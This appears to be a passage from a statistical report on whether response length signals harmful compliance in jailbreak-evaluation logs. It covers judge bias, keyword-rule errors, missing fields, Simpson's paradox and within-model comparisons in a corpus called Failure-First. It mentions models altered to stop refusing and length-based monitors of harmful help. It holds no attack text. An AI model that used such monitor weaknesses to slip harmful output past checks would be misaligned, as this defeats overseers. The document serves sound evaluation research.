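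Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. According to an automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% and Sonnet to 78.9%, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). The rates were 92% and 90% according to human labels, not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.38). Most of the apparent gap came from the judge, which underestimated Sonnet's safety more than o1's.

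Model judges often favour long responses. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked twelve model judges to choose between pairs of responses that people had also compared. The judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time on average, and people chose it 60.2% of the time. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer response 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long as the other, but no more often than people did when the lengths were similar. The comparisons were mostly about ordinary quality and left out refusals, so they don't measure a false-alarm rate for long refusals.

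*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering the question because it compares length with harmfulness scores among refusals only. This removes the usual reason for a correlation, which is that helping takes more words than declining. Of 998 refusals, 96.3% received the safest of five scores. Longer refusals scored as slightly more harmful (a correlation of 0.208), and a correlation in this direction would create a false length signal.

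Either the judge penalised length itself, or the longer refusals contained slightly more questionable material. A control supports the second explanation, because the judge still gave refusals the safest score when Zhang and colleagues padded them with empty wording. But every response in the main check stopped at 100 tokens, and the refusals with token counts in the Failure-First corpus average 712 tokens, so the result is only weakly reassuring about them.

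### The keyword rule in the Failure-First corpus

Failure-First's labels are more worrying because most of the corpus has only keyword-rule labels, with none from a model judge. According to the project's grading audit, one public prompt set of 694 results has no model-judge labels, so the grading method varies with the prompts.

Failure-First compared keyword labels with model-judge labels on 4,875 results that had both. The keyword rule labelled 3,851 of them as compliance, but the model judges confirmed only 1,258 of those as full or partial compliance. Failure-First calls the remaining 67.3% over-reporting, but that figure includes 953 cases where the query was harmless and another 585 where the judge couldn't grade the response or something had failed. It also includes 354 responses that were worded as refusals but contained the harmful content, so the keyword label was arguably correct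 for those.

A fairer test of the rule keeps only the results that the model judges called plain compliance or plain refusal:

| | Keyword rule: compliance | Keyword rule: refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge: compliance | 788 | 36 |
| Model judge: refusal | 700 | 824 |

If the model judges are right, the keyword rule misses 4% of compliances (36 of 824) and wrongly flags 46% of refusals (700 of 1,524). Both figures are approximate, since the reference labels come from a mixture of models, some of them very small.

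Errors this common would weaken a real length signal even if they had nothing to do with length. Let $a$ be the share of labelled compliances that are real, and $b$ the share of labelled refusals that are real. A pair of one labelled compliance and one labelled refusal is what it seems with probability $ab$ and exactly the wrong way round with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. Otherwise, it contains two responses of the same kind and carries no information. This gives

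$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{labelled}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

Here $a$ is 0.53 and $b$ is 0.96, so a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear as about 0.62.

But the errors probably do depend on length. Failure-First's *we were wrong defenses do work* describes responses in which a model discusses a request, explains why it is harmful and then declines. The keyword rule counts the discussion as compliance. Instructions that make a model reason more carefully about safety lead to longer discussions and more of these false alarms. Failure-First's *Grader Comparison Report* also identifies subtle refusals as the main source of disagreement, and finds that the rule's agreement with better labels ranges from 25% to 81% across model families.

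Failure-First also reports over-reporting of 90.3% for Google's models and 42.7% for Liquid's, and attributes the difference to wordy, polite refusals. That may be part of the reason, but a model that rarely complies will have a high over-reporting rate however it words its refusals, because there are few real compliances to confirm. The share of refusals wrongly labeled as compliance would be a better basis for comparing providers.

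### Why one agreement figure is not enough

Studies often summarise agreement between judges with *Cohen's kappa*, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is 0.834 across all of Failure-First's results with both kinds of label, but 0.126 without one huge imported set. The imported responses come from models that someone had altered to stop them refusing, so nearly any judge would label most of them the same way. The high figure therefore shows little about agreement on the harder cases.

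Agreement between detectors can also change a great deal when only the model changes. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) applied two pattern-based detectors of investment warnings to several checkpoints (saved versions) of one model. When the looser detector found a warning, the stricter one also found one 44% of the time for one checkpoint and 99% for another. The checkpoints wrote responses of very different lengths, but length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because agreement stayed roughly flat in two of three checkpoints when Han assigned the response length. A judge tested on one model may therefore need testing again on the next.

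### How dropped records create a signal

Most analyses leave out some records, and the effect depends on which ones. Let $k$ be the share of records that an analyst keeps in each of four groups: long compliances ($LC$), short compliances ($SC$), long refusals ($LR$) and short refusals ($SR$). The odds ratio between length and compliance becomes

$$\text{OR}_{\text{kept}} = \text{OR}_{\text{all}} \times \frac{k_{LC}\,k_{SR}}{k_{SC}\,k_{LR}}.$$

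If the share of records kept depends only on length, or only on compliance, the fraction equals 1 and the odds ratio doesn't change. But suppose the analyst keeps 90% of every group except long refusals, and only 60% of those because the rest were too confusing for the judge to grade. The fraction is then 1.5, which produces the same false signal as the biased judge did earlier, even though every remaining label is correct.

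Outside the imported set, 30.7% of Failure-First's model-judge verdicts are ungradeable responses or errors, and analyses of compliance exclude them.

The choice of labels matters too, since Failure-First's length analysis leaves out two in-between ones (partial compliance, and refusal wording with harmful content). *Corpus Pattern Mining* gives average answer lengths for all four labels among 958 results from reasoning models, which makes it possible to calculate the effect of this choice:

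| Treatment of the two in-between labels | Average compliance minus average refusal |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 802 tokens |
| Count both as compliance | 748 tokens |
| Count both as refusal | 605 tokens |

The direction stays the same, but the difference is a quarter smaller in the last row than in the first. Counting both as refusal would be hard to defend when the responses contain the harmful content, so the second row is probably the most reasonable choice for a monitor that has to catch any harmful help.

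Another common mistake is to compare only the questions that a model answered. Han tested a model on 8,139 ambiguous social questions, for which the correct answer was that nobody could know. After safety training, the number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, and almost all of the 535 were on questions that had already received a stereotyped answer before the training. Definite answers fell by a larger proportion, from 1,620 to 575, so the share of them that were stereotyped rose from 86% to 93%. Looking only at that share could make the model seem to have become more prejudiced.

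The two percentages describe different sets of questions, so comparing them doesn't show a change in the model's preferences. The same problem arises if an analyst compares the length or harmfulness of two models' responses after removing each model's refusals. When measuring usable harmful detail, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by all 520 prompts for every model, including those it refused.

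### Token caps and judges that stop reading

A cap on response length affects averages more than rankings. Suppose four compliances would be 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 tokens long without a cap, and the refusals average 250. The difference in averages is 1,250 tokens. A cap of 1,000 tokens cuts off the two longest compliances and reduces the difference to 550. If the analyst then drops the capped responses as incomplete, the difference falls to 350. The AUROC for response length is 1 in all three cases if every refusal is shorter than 400 tokens and the labels don't change.

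The labels may change, however, if the cap removes the harmful part. According to Beyer and colleagues, the field has no standard for how much text a model should generate or how much of it a judge should read. They recommend letting the model finish its response and judging all of it.

Limiting how much of each response the judge reads can cause a related error. In two of the checks by Zhang and colleagues, the judge read at most 4,000 characters of each response, which did no harm because the responses were so short. In a log of long responses, the judge would miss any help that came after a long introduction, so it would miss more of the long compliances than the short ones. This would weaken a length signal, so a biased judge doesn't always exaggerate one.

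### When only some records have the field

Missing fields produced contradictory length figures in the Failure-First corpus. *Corpus Pattern Mining* reports that compliant responses average 946 tokens and 442 characters, while refusals average 712 tokens and 1,768 characters. Compliant responses are thus a third longer than refusals in tokens but a quarter as long in characters.

Failure-First suggests that compliances contain more code and refusals more prose. That difference can't explain the numbers, which work out to less than half a character per token for the compliances. A token of English text usually covers several characters, and code isn't very different.

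More likely, the two averages come from different records. A database average skips any record in which the field is empty. Stored text exists for 21,889 compliances, but the main length analysis, which needs token counts, has only 1,751 records of any kind. If 5% of the compliances had token counts and averaged 3,800 characters, a normal length for 946 tokens, the other 95% would need to average about 265 characters for the overall average to be 442.

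The corpus contains a large, unusual set of results imported from altered models, which could account for this. The grading audit counts only 12,485 results outside that set, but 37,707 results with text are labeled as full or partial compliance, so at least about 25,000 of these must be imported. If those imported responses are short and mostly lack token counts, they lower the average character count without affecting the average token count.

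A second possible cause is that some token counts include reasoning that the stored text leaves out, since even the refusals have only 2.5 characters per token, which is low for English. Calculating both averages on the records that have both fields would test the first cause, and repeating this for models that don't reason would test the second.

The mix of labels also depends on which field an analyst needs. These shares come from the counts in *Corpus Pattern Mining*:

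| Records with | Number | Compliance | Partial | Refusal | Refusal wording with harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | 42,515 | 51% | 37% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Duration | 3,972 | 51% | 9% | 37% | 3% |
| Reasoning tokens | 958 | 46% | 11% | 36% | 6% |

Refusals are more than three times as common among records with a duration as among records with text. Whether a record has a given field therefore helps predict its label, and probably its model and provider too. *VerbosityGuard*, a paper on using length as a filter, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA return token counts by default. Its results cover 51 models and nine providers, far fewer models than the corpus contains.

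### The checks in order

The first check is to relabel a sample of responses by hand. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's label, the model, the provider or the timings. They will still see how long each response is, so they need written rules beforehand for responses that help only partly or that give a warning and then help. To get enough examples of each kind, the analyst samples separately from short compliances, short refusals, long compliances and long refusals, using the judge's labels.

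Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for each new attack or defence. Splitting these evenly over the four groups leaves 25 in each, so an error rate of 25% has a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points. A sample this size is enough to catch a judge that fails badly but not to correct its results. Failure-First's audit counts 76 human-labelled samples from four models, while its *Grader Comparison Report* mentions 300, neither of which is large for a corpus of this size.

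The analyst then calculates the judge's error rates in each length band, weighting each relabelled record by the number of records it represents. Suppose the long band has 1,000 records, of which the judge labelled 575 as compliance and 425 as refusal, and people relabel 100 from each group. They find 22 refusals among the labelled compliances and 88 among the labelled refusals. Each relabelled record represents 5.75 records in the compliance group and 4.25 in the refusal group. The false-alarm rate, the share of actual refusals that the judge labelled as compliance, is therefore (22 × 5.75) / (22 × 5.75 + 88 × 4.25), or about 25%. Without the weights, it would be 22 out of 110, or 20%.

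A second judge that labels all the records can extend the check to those nobody has time to read. The analyst should compare how often the two judges disagree in each length band and for each model. If disagreement rises with length, at least one judge has errors that depend on length. Even if it doesn't, the judges may still share the same bias. The five best judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). When one judge was wrong on a comparison, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall.

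The analyst should next make a table of missing fields, with a row for each combination of model and label. Each row should show how many records there are, how many have each of token counts, durations and reasoning tokens, how many reached the cap, and how many the analysis drops. A length result can't cover a model that has no token counts. If a model's refusals have token counts far more often than its compliances do, the analyst should find out why before comparing them. Records without a usable label need their own row, and the relabelling sample should include some of them to check whether they were mostly long refusals.

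Finally, the analyst can correct the compliance rates for known errors. In length band $b$, let $m_b$ be the labelled compliance rate, $e_b$ the share of compliances that the judge misses and $f_b$ the share of refusals that it wrongly flags. The labelled rate is $m_b = p_b(1-e_b) + (1-p_b)f_b$, and solving for the true rate gives

$$p_b = \frac{m_b - f_b}{1 - e_b - f_b}.$$

In the opening example, this gives (0.475 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.5 for short responses and (0.575 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 0.5 for long ones, so the false signal disappears. The error rates must be specific to each band. If the analyst used the average false-alarm rate of 15% for both, the corrected rates would be 43% and 57%, and the false gap would grow from 10 points to 13.

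Failure-First suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported compliance rate by the share of compliance labels that a better judge confirms. That share depends on how often a model complies, so a share measured on one model doesn't apply to another. In the table of plain compliances and refusals, the share is 53%. A keyword rule that flags 46% of refusals as compliance would report a 46% compliance rate for a model that never complied. Multiplying by 53% would still leave 24%, while the formula gives zero.

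When the hand-labelled sample comes from the same records, its weighted average already gives the true rate, so the formula is unnecessary. The formula is useful for other records that the same judge labelled, such as a later campaign, if the judge's error rates are likely to be the same there. It corrects the rate for a group but can't show which labels are wrong.

The correction also adds uncertainty. If the analyst estimated the error rates in the opening example from 100 real compliances and 100 real refusals in each band, the corrected difference between long and short responses would have a 95% margin of error of about ±9 points, even with unlimited records labelled by the judge. That is nearly as large as the false gap of 10 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many hand labels.

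## Comparing responses within the same model and prompt

Response length can predict compliance across a pooled log without helping to predict what any one model will do, even if the labels are perfect and no records are missing. To measure how much of a length signal arises this way, an analyst can separate comparisons between responses from the same model to the same prompt from comparisons across different models or prompts.

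### Simpson's paradox in a log

Suppose a team sends one prompt 100 times to each of two models. Model A complies 90 times and writes about 1,000 tokens whether it complies or refuses. Model B complies 10 times and writes about 300 tokens either way. Length therefore does not predict compliance within either model.

The pooled log contains 100 compliances averaging 930 tokens and 100 refusals averaging 370. Pairing every compliance with every refusal gives 10,000 pairs. In 8,100 of them, the compliance comes from model A and the refusal from model B, and the compliance is longer because model A writes longer responses. In 100 pairs the models are reversed and the refusal is longer. Both responses come from the same model in the remaining 1,800, and the compliance is longer in about half of those. The compliance is therefore longer in about 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs, which gives a pooled AUROC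 of 0.90. But length would not help a company running only model A tell compliances from refusals.

This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association appears, disappears or reverses when an analyst divides the data into groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Pearson and Yule described it around 1900, half a century before the Simpson paper it is named after. The case here, with no association in any group but a strong one in the pooled data, is called Yule's association paradox.

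A false signal of this kind needs a grouping variable related to both length and compliance. If models A and B both complied half the time, the pairs in which the compliance is longer would balance the pairs in which the refusal is longer, and the pooled AUROC would be 0.5. Pooling can still weaken a real signal when compliance rates are equal. Suppose both models comply half the time, every compliance is longer than every refusal from the same model, and everything model A writes is longer than anything model B writes. The AUROC is then 1 within each model but only 0.75 in the pool.

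Both errors occur in practice. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) compared a similarity measure with how well three models carried a skill from one language to another. The pooled correlation was −0.18, but the correlations within the three models were +0.37, +0.51 and +0.60. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examined possible indicators of difficulty in African-language tasks. One statistic's correlation with the outcome fell from +0.296 to +0.061 after controlling for language, while another's went from −0.009 to −0.127. An analyst who chose between them by pooled correlation would have kept the one with the weaker correlation after controlling for language.

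### Splitting the pooled AUROC

The example's arithmetic works for any log. Let cell $c$ contain $C_c$ compliances and $R_c$ refusals, and let $C$ and $R$ be the totals. The pooled AUROC is the average score over all $C \times R$ pairs, with a tie scoring 0.5. Of these, $\sum_c C_c R_c$ pairs come from the same cell, so their share is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_c C_c R_c}{C \times R}.$$

An average over all pairs is the average over same-cell pairs and the average over different-cell pairs, each weighted by its share. This gives the identity in Bulut's study of early reasoning:

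$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

In the example, λ is (90 × 10 + 10 × 90) / 10,000 = 0.18. The within-cell AUROC is 0.5 and the between-cell AUROC is 8,100 / 8,200, or 0.988. The identity gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, as before.

In *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, Sudjianto and Liu (2025) prove a more detailed version with a separate AUROC for every combination of groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) had already used the two-group version. The more detailed version can show which models produce a pooled signal. In the example, nearly all of the signal comes from comparing model A's compliances with model B's refusals.

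λ is usually small in a large log. If all cells have the same size and compliance rate, it is one divided by the number of cells. With 500 such cells, raising the within-cell AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would raise the pooled figure by only 0.001. If each cell has just one attempt, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC contains no information at all about the cell claim.

### What happened to a signal in mathematics

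Bulut applied this argument to claims that the start of a model's reasoning can predict whether its answer will be correct. Earlier studies had trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, and reported AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut instead scored each response by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, a rough measure of how easy the problem is. This score uses neither the text of the question nor the reasoning. On 192,315 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it had an AUROC of 0.873, even though it was based on only one other attempt for 92% of the problems.

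Bulut then reconstructed a published probe on 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each. Using only the first four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Its AUROC within problems was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), based on the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare. The within-problem AUROC stayed close to chance at all ten points Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens, so the probe had mostly learned which problems were hard.

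Bulut later trained a separate probe for each problem and found some exceptions that the average had hidden. Three of the 22 problems showed a strong signal from the start. In two of those, the successful attempts were four to six times as long as the failed ones.

These results show that a pooled AUROC of 0.85 can occur with no average signal within cells. But they concern correct answers in mathematics, and the probe read activations from the opening of the text, so they don't show that the length of a finished response is uninformative about harmful compliance. Length is more likely to be informative there, because giving help usually takes more words than declining.

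The relationship between a signal and an outcome can also have a different shape within cells than across them. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten responses to each mathematics question from two small reasoning models. Across questions, incorrect responses were much longer than correct ones, averaging 6,106 tokens against 2,460 for one model on the harder question set. But among responses to the same question, accuracy usually rose with length at first and then fell. An AUROC can be near 0.5 for a curve like that, because it measures only whether one group tends to be longer. Plotting the compliance rate against length rank within each cell can show a curve that the AUROC misses.

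### The Failure-First results by provider

Failure-First's main length report found that 798 compliances averaged 1,356 tokens and 953 refusals averaged 857. The pooled AUROC was 0.651, with a 95% interval of 0.626 to 0.677. The report also gives results for nine providers, from which the last column follows:

| Provider | Compliances | Refusals | Ratio of mean lengths | AUROC | Share of same-provider pairs |
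|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openai | 36 | 45 | 3.68 | 0.836 | 1.3% |
| nvidia | 104 | 158 | 2.40 | 0.784 | 13.3% |
| meta-llama | 106 | 131 | 1.72 | 0.733 | 11.3% |
| mistralai | 43 | 94 | 1.13 | 0.674 | 3.3% |
| deepseek | 63 | 61 | 1.34 | 0.657 | 3.1% |
| ollama | 360 | 226 | 1.13 | 0.613 | 66.0% |
| liquid | 39 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.512 | 1.0% |
| Qwen | 17 | 23 | 1.36 | 0.482 | 0.3% |
| meta | 12 | 40 | 1.09 | 0.456 | 0.4% |

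Weighting each provider's AUROC by its number of pairs gives an average of about 0.65, the same as the pooled figure. Differences between providers therefore don't explain the signal. The comparison is inexact, because the nine rows leave out 18 compliances and 144 refusals that are in the pooled total.

The average also depends heavily on the Ollama row, which supplies two thirds of the pairs. Without it, the average would be 0.73. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own machines, so that row probably mixes many models. Most of the other rows are named after model developers, which often don't run the models themselves. The table therefore doesn't control for model or prompt, and it may not even control for provider, meaning the service that returned the response.

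Failure-First calls the signal universal because the mean length of compliances is higher in all nine rows. But the AUROC is near or below 0.5 for liquid, Qwen and meta. This can happen when a few very long compliances raise the mean. If three compliances have 200, 250 and 3,000 tokens and three refusals have 300, 400 and 500, the compliances average nearly three times as long, yet the AUROC is 0.33.

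Two of those three rows also fall below the report's minimum of 20 compliances and 20 refusals, since Qwen has 17 compliances and meta has 12. With so few records, their AUROCs have margins of error of almost ±0.2, so they are weak evidence against a signal too. The seven providers that meet the minimum all have an AUROC above 0.5, though liquid's is barely above it.

### The same question by model

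Failure-First's model-by-model check uses 832 records labeled by model judges and leaves out the models altered to stop refusing. It mentions 27 models, but the 12 in its results table account for all 832 records.

| Model | Compliances | Refusals | Compliance rate | Ratio of median lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 24B | 11 | 19 | 37% | 0.52 |
| LFM 1.2B | 32 | 29 | 52% | 0.86 |
| Llama 70B (free) | 46 | 27 | 63% | 1.08 |
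| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33 | 54 | 38% | 1.15 |
| Nemotron 9B | 39 | 36 | 52% | 1.17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 40 | 54 | 43% | 2.27 |
| Llama 70B | 54 | 81 | 40% | 3.27 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 23 | 49 | 32% | 3.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14 | 12 | 54% | 5.76 |
| Nemotron 12B VL | 27 | 37 | 42% | 8.25 |
| Nemotron 30B | 29 | 34 | 46% | 9.66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 22 | 30 | 42% | 30.56 |

The seven models with ratios above 2 show a statistically significant difference after correction for twelve comparisons. The other five don't, including the two whose typical compliance is shorter than their typical refusal. Devstral has only 30 records, so its low ratio could easily be due to chance.

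Same-model pairs make up 16,039 of the 170,940 pairs, so λ is about 0.09. A pooled AUROC on these records would therefore depend mostly on comparisons between different models. Failure-First doesn't report this AUROC, but the z-score of 8.86 from its rank test on the pooled lengths converts to about 0.68.

The table also allows a test of whether the choice of model alone could produce this figure. Ranking models by their compliance rates gives the highest AUROC of any score that depends only on the model, which is 0.59 on these records. Length does clearly better, so the signal can't come only from some models being both wordy and compliant. The compliance rates here range from 32% to 63%, compared with 10% and 90% in the invented example.

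Failure-First reports the length difference for each model as Cohen's *d*, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, which allows a rough estimate of the within-model AUROC. If lengths followed normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC would be $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Converting the twelve values and averaging them, weighted by pairs, gives about 0.70. Real lengths are skewed, but the converted values are all within 0.09 of the actual AUROCs that the main report gives for six of these models. The length signal in this sample therefore seems at least as strong within models as in the pool.

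Differences in how models refuse probably explain much of the spread in ratios. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. A refusal without reasons is usually short, so even a fairly short compliant response will be long by comparison. Training can determine refusal length almost directly. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of a model on a fixed refusal, and its refusals averaged 17 words, much shorter than those produced by a different training method.

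Comparing responses within one model still leaves the prompt uncontrolled, and it could matter. Li, Wang and colleagues found that models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. Refusals on sexual and violent topics were also the least likely to offer a worked-out safe alternative, which probably makes them shorter. A model's short refusals may therefore come mostly from topics on which it almost never complies. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), refusal length also differed between some of the demographic groups that the prompts were about.

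Failure-First could check this with a small change to the database query it published for the model-by-model check. The query already links each result to its prompt, but it retrieves only the model, label and token count. Adding the prompt's identifier would show how many cells contain both labels.

### Two results that depend on the mix

The length signal reverses when Failure-First measures characters across the wider corpus, where 20,243 compliances average 333 characters and 4,940 refusals average 1,006. Failure-First attributes the reversal to models altered to stop refusing, which produced 7,893 of the compliances, averaging about 217 characters. These models hardly ever refuse, so their short responses lower the compliance average and leave the refusal average almost unchanged.

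But removing them only raises the ratio from 0.33 to 0.39. Failure-First attributes the rest to compressed versions of Qwen models that also write short responses, and concludes that analysts need token counts. The more likely problem, as with the conflicting averages in *Corpus Pattern Mining*, is that the two analyses cover different records. Switching to tokens wouldn't fix that if the same models stayed in the pool.

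Failure-First also doesn't control which prompts it sends on which date, so the mix can change over time. This alone could explain why the small DeepSeek model discussed earlier went from 88.7% compliance in February to 59.4% in March. Suppose the model complies with 95% of easy prompts and 35% of hard ones in both months. If 90% of the February prompts were easy but only 40% of the March ones were, its compliance rate would fall from 89% to 59% without any change in the model. A second model in the corpus fell from 40.0% to 23.2% within four days, which also looks more like a change in the tests than in the model.

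A shift like this creates a length signal if the prompts in one campaign also call for longer answers. Comparing only prompts that appear in both campaigns avoids the problem. If there are too few, the analyst can weight the results to a common mix of prompts. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) weighted results from two models that had received different prompts to the same mix of prompt severity. The weighted rates of harmful responses were 11.8% and 11.2%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −3.7 to +5.1 percentage points. Weighting removes only the differences the analyst has measured, and two prompts of equal severity can still call for answers of very different lengths.

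### Cells with only one outcome

If a model refused a prompt all ten times, we know how long its refusals are but not how long a compliant response would have been. The product $C_c R_c$ in the formula for λ is zero for that cell, so the cell adds nothing to a within-cell comparison.

Often, all of a model's responses to a prompt get the same label. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful prompts and collected 20 responses to each prompt from each model, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, only 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one of three labels (refusal, partial compliance and compliance). With five attempts at a temperature of 1.0, the share was 13% to 24%. Leaving out partial compliance would lower it further.

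The remaining cells aren't typical of the log. Larsen classed 89% of copyright requests as unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. A within-cell result about length could therefore come mostly from copyright requests, so analysts should report which topics and models the pairs come from.

Judge errors also matter more here than in the pool. If the judge mislabels one response in a cell of ten refusals as compliance, the cell looks mixed, and all nine of its pairs compare one refusal with another. If the judge tends to mislabel long refusals, these cells will add a false association between length and compliance. Mixed cells are therefore worth relabeling by hand first, especially those where only one response has the minority label.

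### Stratification and matched pairs

*Stratification* means calculating the result separately in each cell and then averaging. It requires few assumptions and can reveal cells that behave differently, but the analyst has to choose the weights. Weighting by pairs matches the estimand $\theta_{\text{cell}}$, but it gives a cell with 50 compliances and 50 refusals 100 times the weight of a cell with five of each. Weighting every mixed cell equally avoids this but makes the result noisier. Bulut reported results of 0.496 and 0.515 under two weightings. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) also calculates length correlations separately for each prompt, and weights one of them by pair count when averaging.

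Stratification fails when the cells are too small or when the analyst merges them to get more data. Merging all prompts on the same topic, for example, brings back any confounding from differences between those prompts. Even rewording a prompt can change how often a model refuses. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which studied refusals of harmless tasks, several models refused more often when the wording didn't force them to answer.

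A *matched pair* is one compliance and one refusal from the same cell. The analyst takes the difference in log length for each pair and checks whether the differences tend to be positive. This method is easy to explain, and every cell counts equally if each supplies one pair. However, it wastes data when cells have many responses, and the analyst must choose pairs at random or by a rule fixed in advance.

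Matching on the prompt alone is a fair way to compare models' compliance rates. Hu and colleagues did this by giving the same 600 prompts to six models and using McNemar's test, which counts the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. But when one model complies and another refuses, the difference between their responses reflects both the effect of complying and the models' different writing habits.

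### A separate term for every cell

A *fixed-effects* regression gives each cell its own baseline. With length as the outcome, the model is

$$\log L_i = \alpha_{c_i} + \beta Y_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, $\alpha_{c_i}$ the baseline for its cell, $Y_i$ is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. The estimate of $\beta$ uses only differences within cells, and $e^\beta$ is the typical ratio of a compliance's length to a refusal's. Single-outcome cells don't affect it, since their baseline can absorb any value of $\beta$.

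Predicting compliance from length instead requires logistic regression. An ordinary logistic regression with a separate baseline for each cell exaggerates the effect of length when cells are small. With one compliance and one refusal per cell, the estimated coefficient is exactly twice as large as it should be.

*Conditional logistic regression* avoids this by taking the number of compliances in each cell as given. It asks only which responses were the compliances. For a cell with one compliance of log length $s_C$ and one refusal of log length $s_R$, the likelihood is

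$$\frac{e^{\beta s_C}}{e^{\beta s_C} + e^{\beta s_R}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s_C - s_R)}}.$$

The cell's baseline cancels out. If all responses in a cell have the same label, there is only one way to assign the labels, so the likelihood is 1 for any $\beta$.

Both regressions assume that one $\beta$ fits every cell. This is doubtful for the Failure-First models, whose ratios range from 0.52 to 30.56, and a single average could be wrong for most of them. The analyst can fit a separate $\beta$ for each model if there are enough mixed cells. Neither regression can correct for something that changes between attempts in the same cell, such as the settings.

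### Multilevel models

A *multilevel model* estimates an average effect and how much it varies between models. It also pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, so a model like Devstral with few records can't distort the result much. For length, it might be

$$\log L_i = \alpha + u_{c_i} + (\beta + b_{m_i})\,Y_i + \gamma\,\bar{Y}_{c_i} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $u_{c_i}$ is the cell's deviation from the average length, $b_{m_i}$ is the deviation of model $m_i$'s effect from the average effect $\beta$, and $\bar{Y}_{c_i}$ is the cell's compliance rate. In the statistical model, the values of $u$ and $b$ are random draws from normal distributions.

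The varying slope $b$ matters most for the transfer claim. The twelve Failure-First ratios have a geometric mean of about 2.8, and one standard deviation either side on a log scale runs from about 0.85 to 9.4. Some of that spread is sampling noise, which a multilevel model would separate out, but the spread suggests a new model could have anything from no length signal to a very large one. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models across languages, also lets one slope vary by model, and notes that estimating each model's slope without pulling it towards the average is less stable in a small sample.

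The usual multilevel model can bring confounding back because it leaves out the term with $\bar{Y}$, the cell's compliance rate. This amounts to assuming that a cell's typical length is unrelated to that rate, which was false for models A and B at the start. The error is small with many attempts per cell, but with few attempts the estimate moves towards the pooled comparison. Including the term lets $\gamma$ absorb the differences between cells. If every cell has only one attempt, $\bar{Y}$ equals $Y$, and no model can separate the two effects.

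Leaving out the prompt makes comparisons between models less precise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. When the analysis included a term for the subject but not for the individual question, the standard error of a difference between models was 0.0157. Adding a term for the question reduced it to 0.0130, because all six models tend to do badly on the same questions.

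An analyst also has to decide which factors to treat as random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as random, because the conclusions should cover other prompts, and models as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately. That is reasonable for a claim about particular models, but a claim about new models requires treating models as random, and twelve models is a small sample for estimating how much they vary.

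The intervals can also be too narrow. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) fitted a multilevel logistic model to refusal and harm labels from a small set of prompts. Its intervals were narrower than those from a method with weaker assumptions, partly because the fitting method underestimated the uncertainty.

### Standard errors clustered by prompt

Ten responses to one prompt contain less information than one response to each of ten prompts. If each prompt has $m$ responses with a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of an average is $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$ times what the usual formula gives. For ten responses and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is about 2.3. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that ignoring such clusters can understate uncertainty by a factor of three or more.

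A simple remedy is to resample whole prompts. In each round, the analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps every response to each drawn prompt, and recalculates the result. Hu and colleagues did this with their 600 prompts, keeping all six models' responses to each prompt together. Failure-First used 5,000 resamples for its interval of 0.626 to 0.677 but doesn't mention keeping responses to the same prompt together. If it resampled individual records, the interval is probably too narrow.

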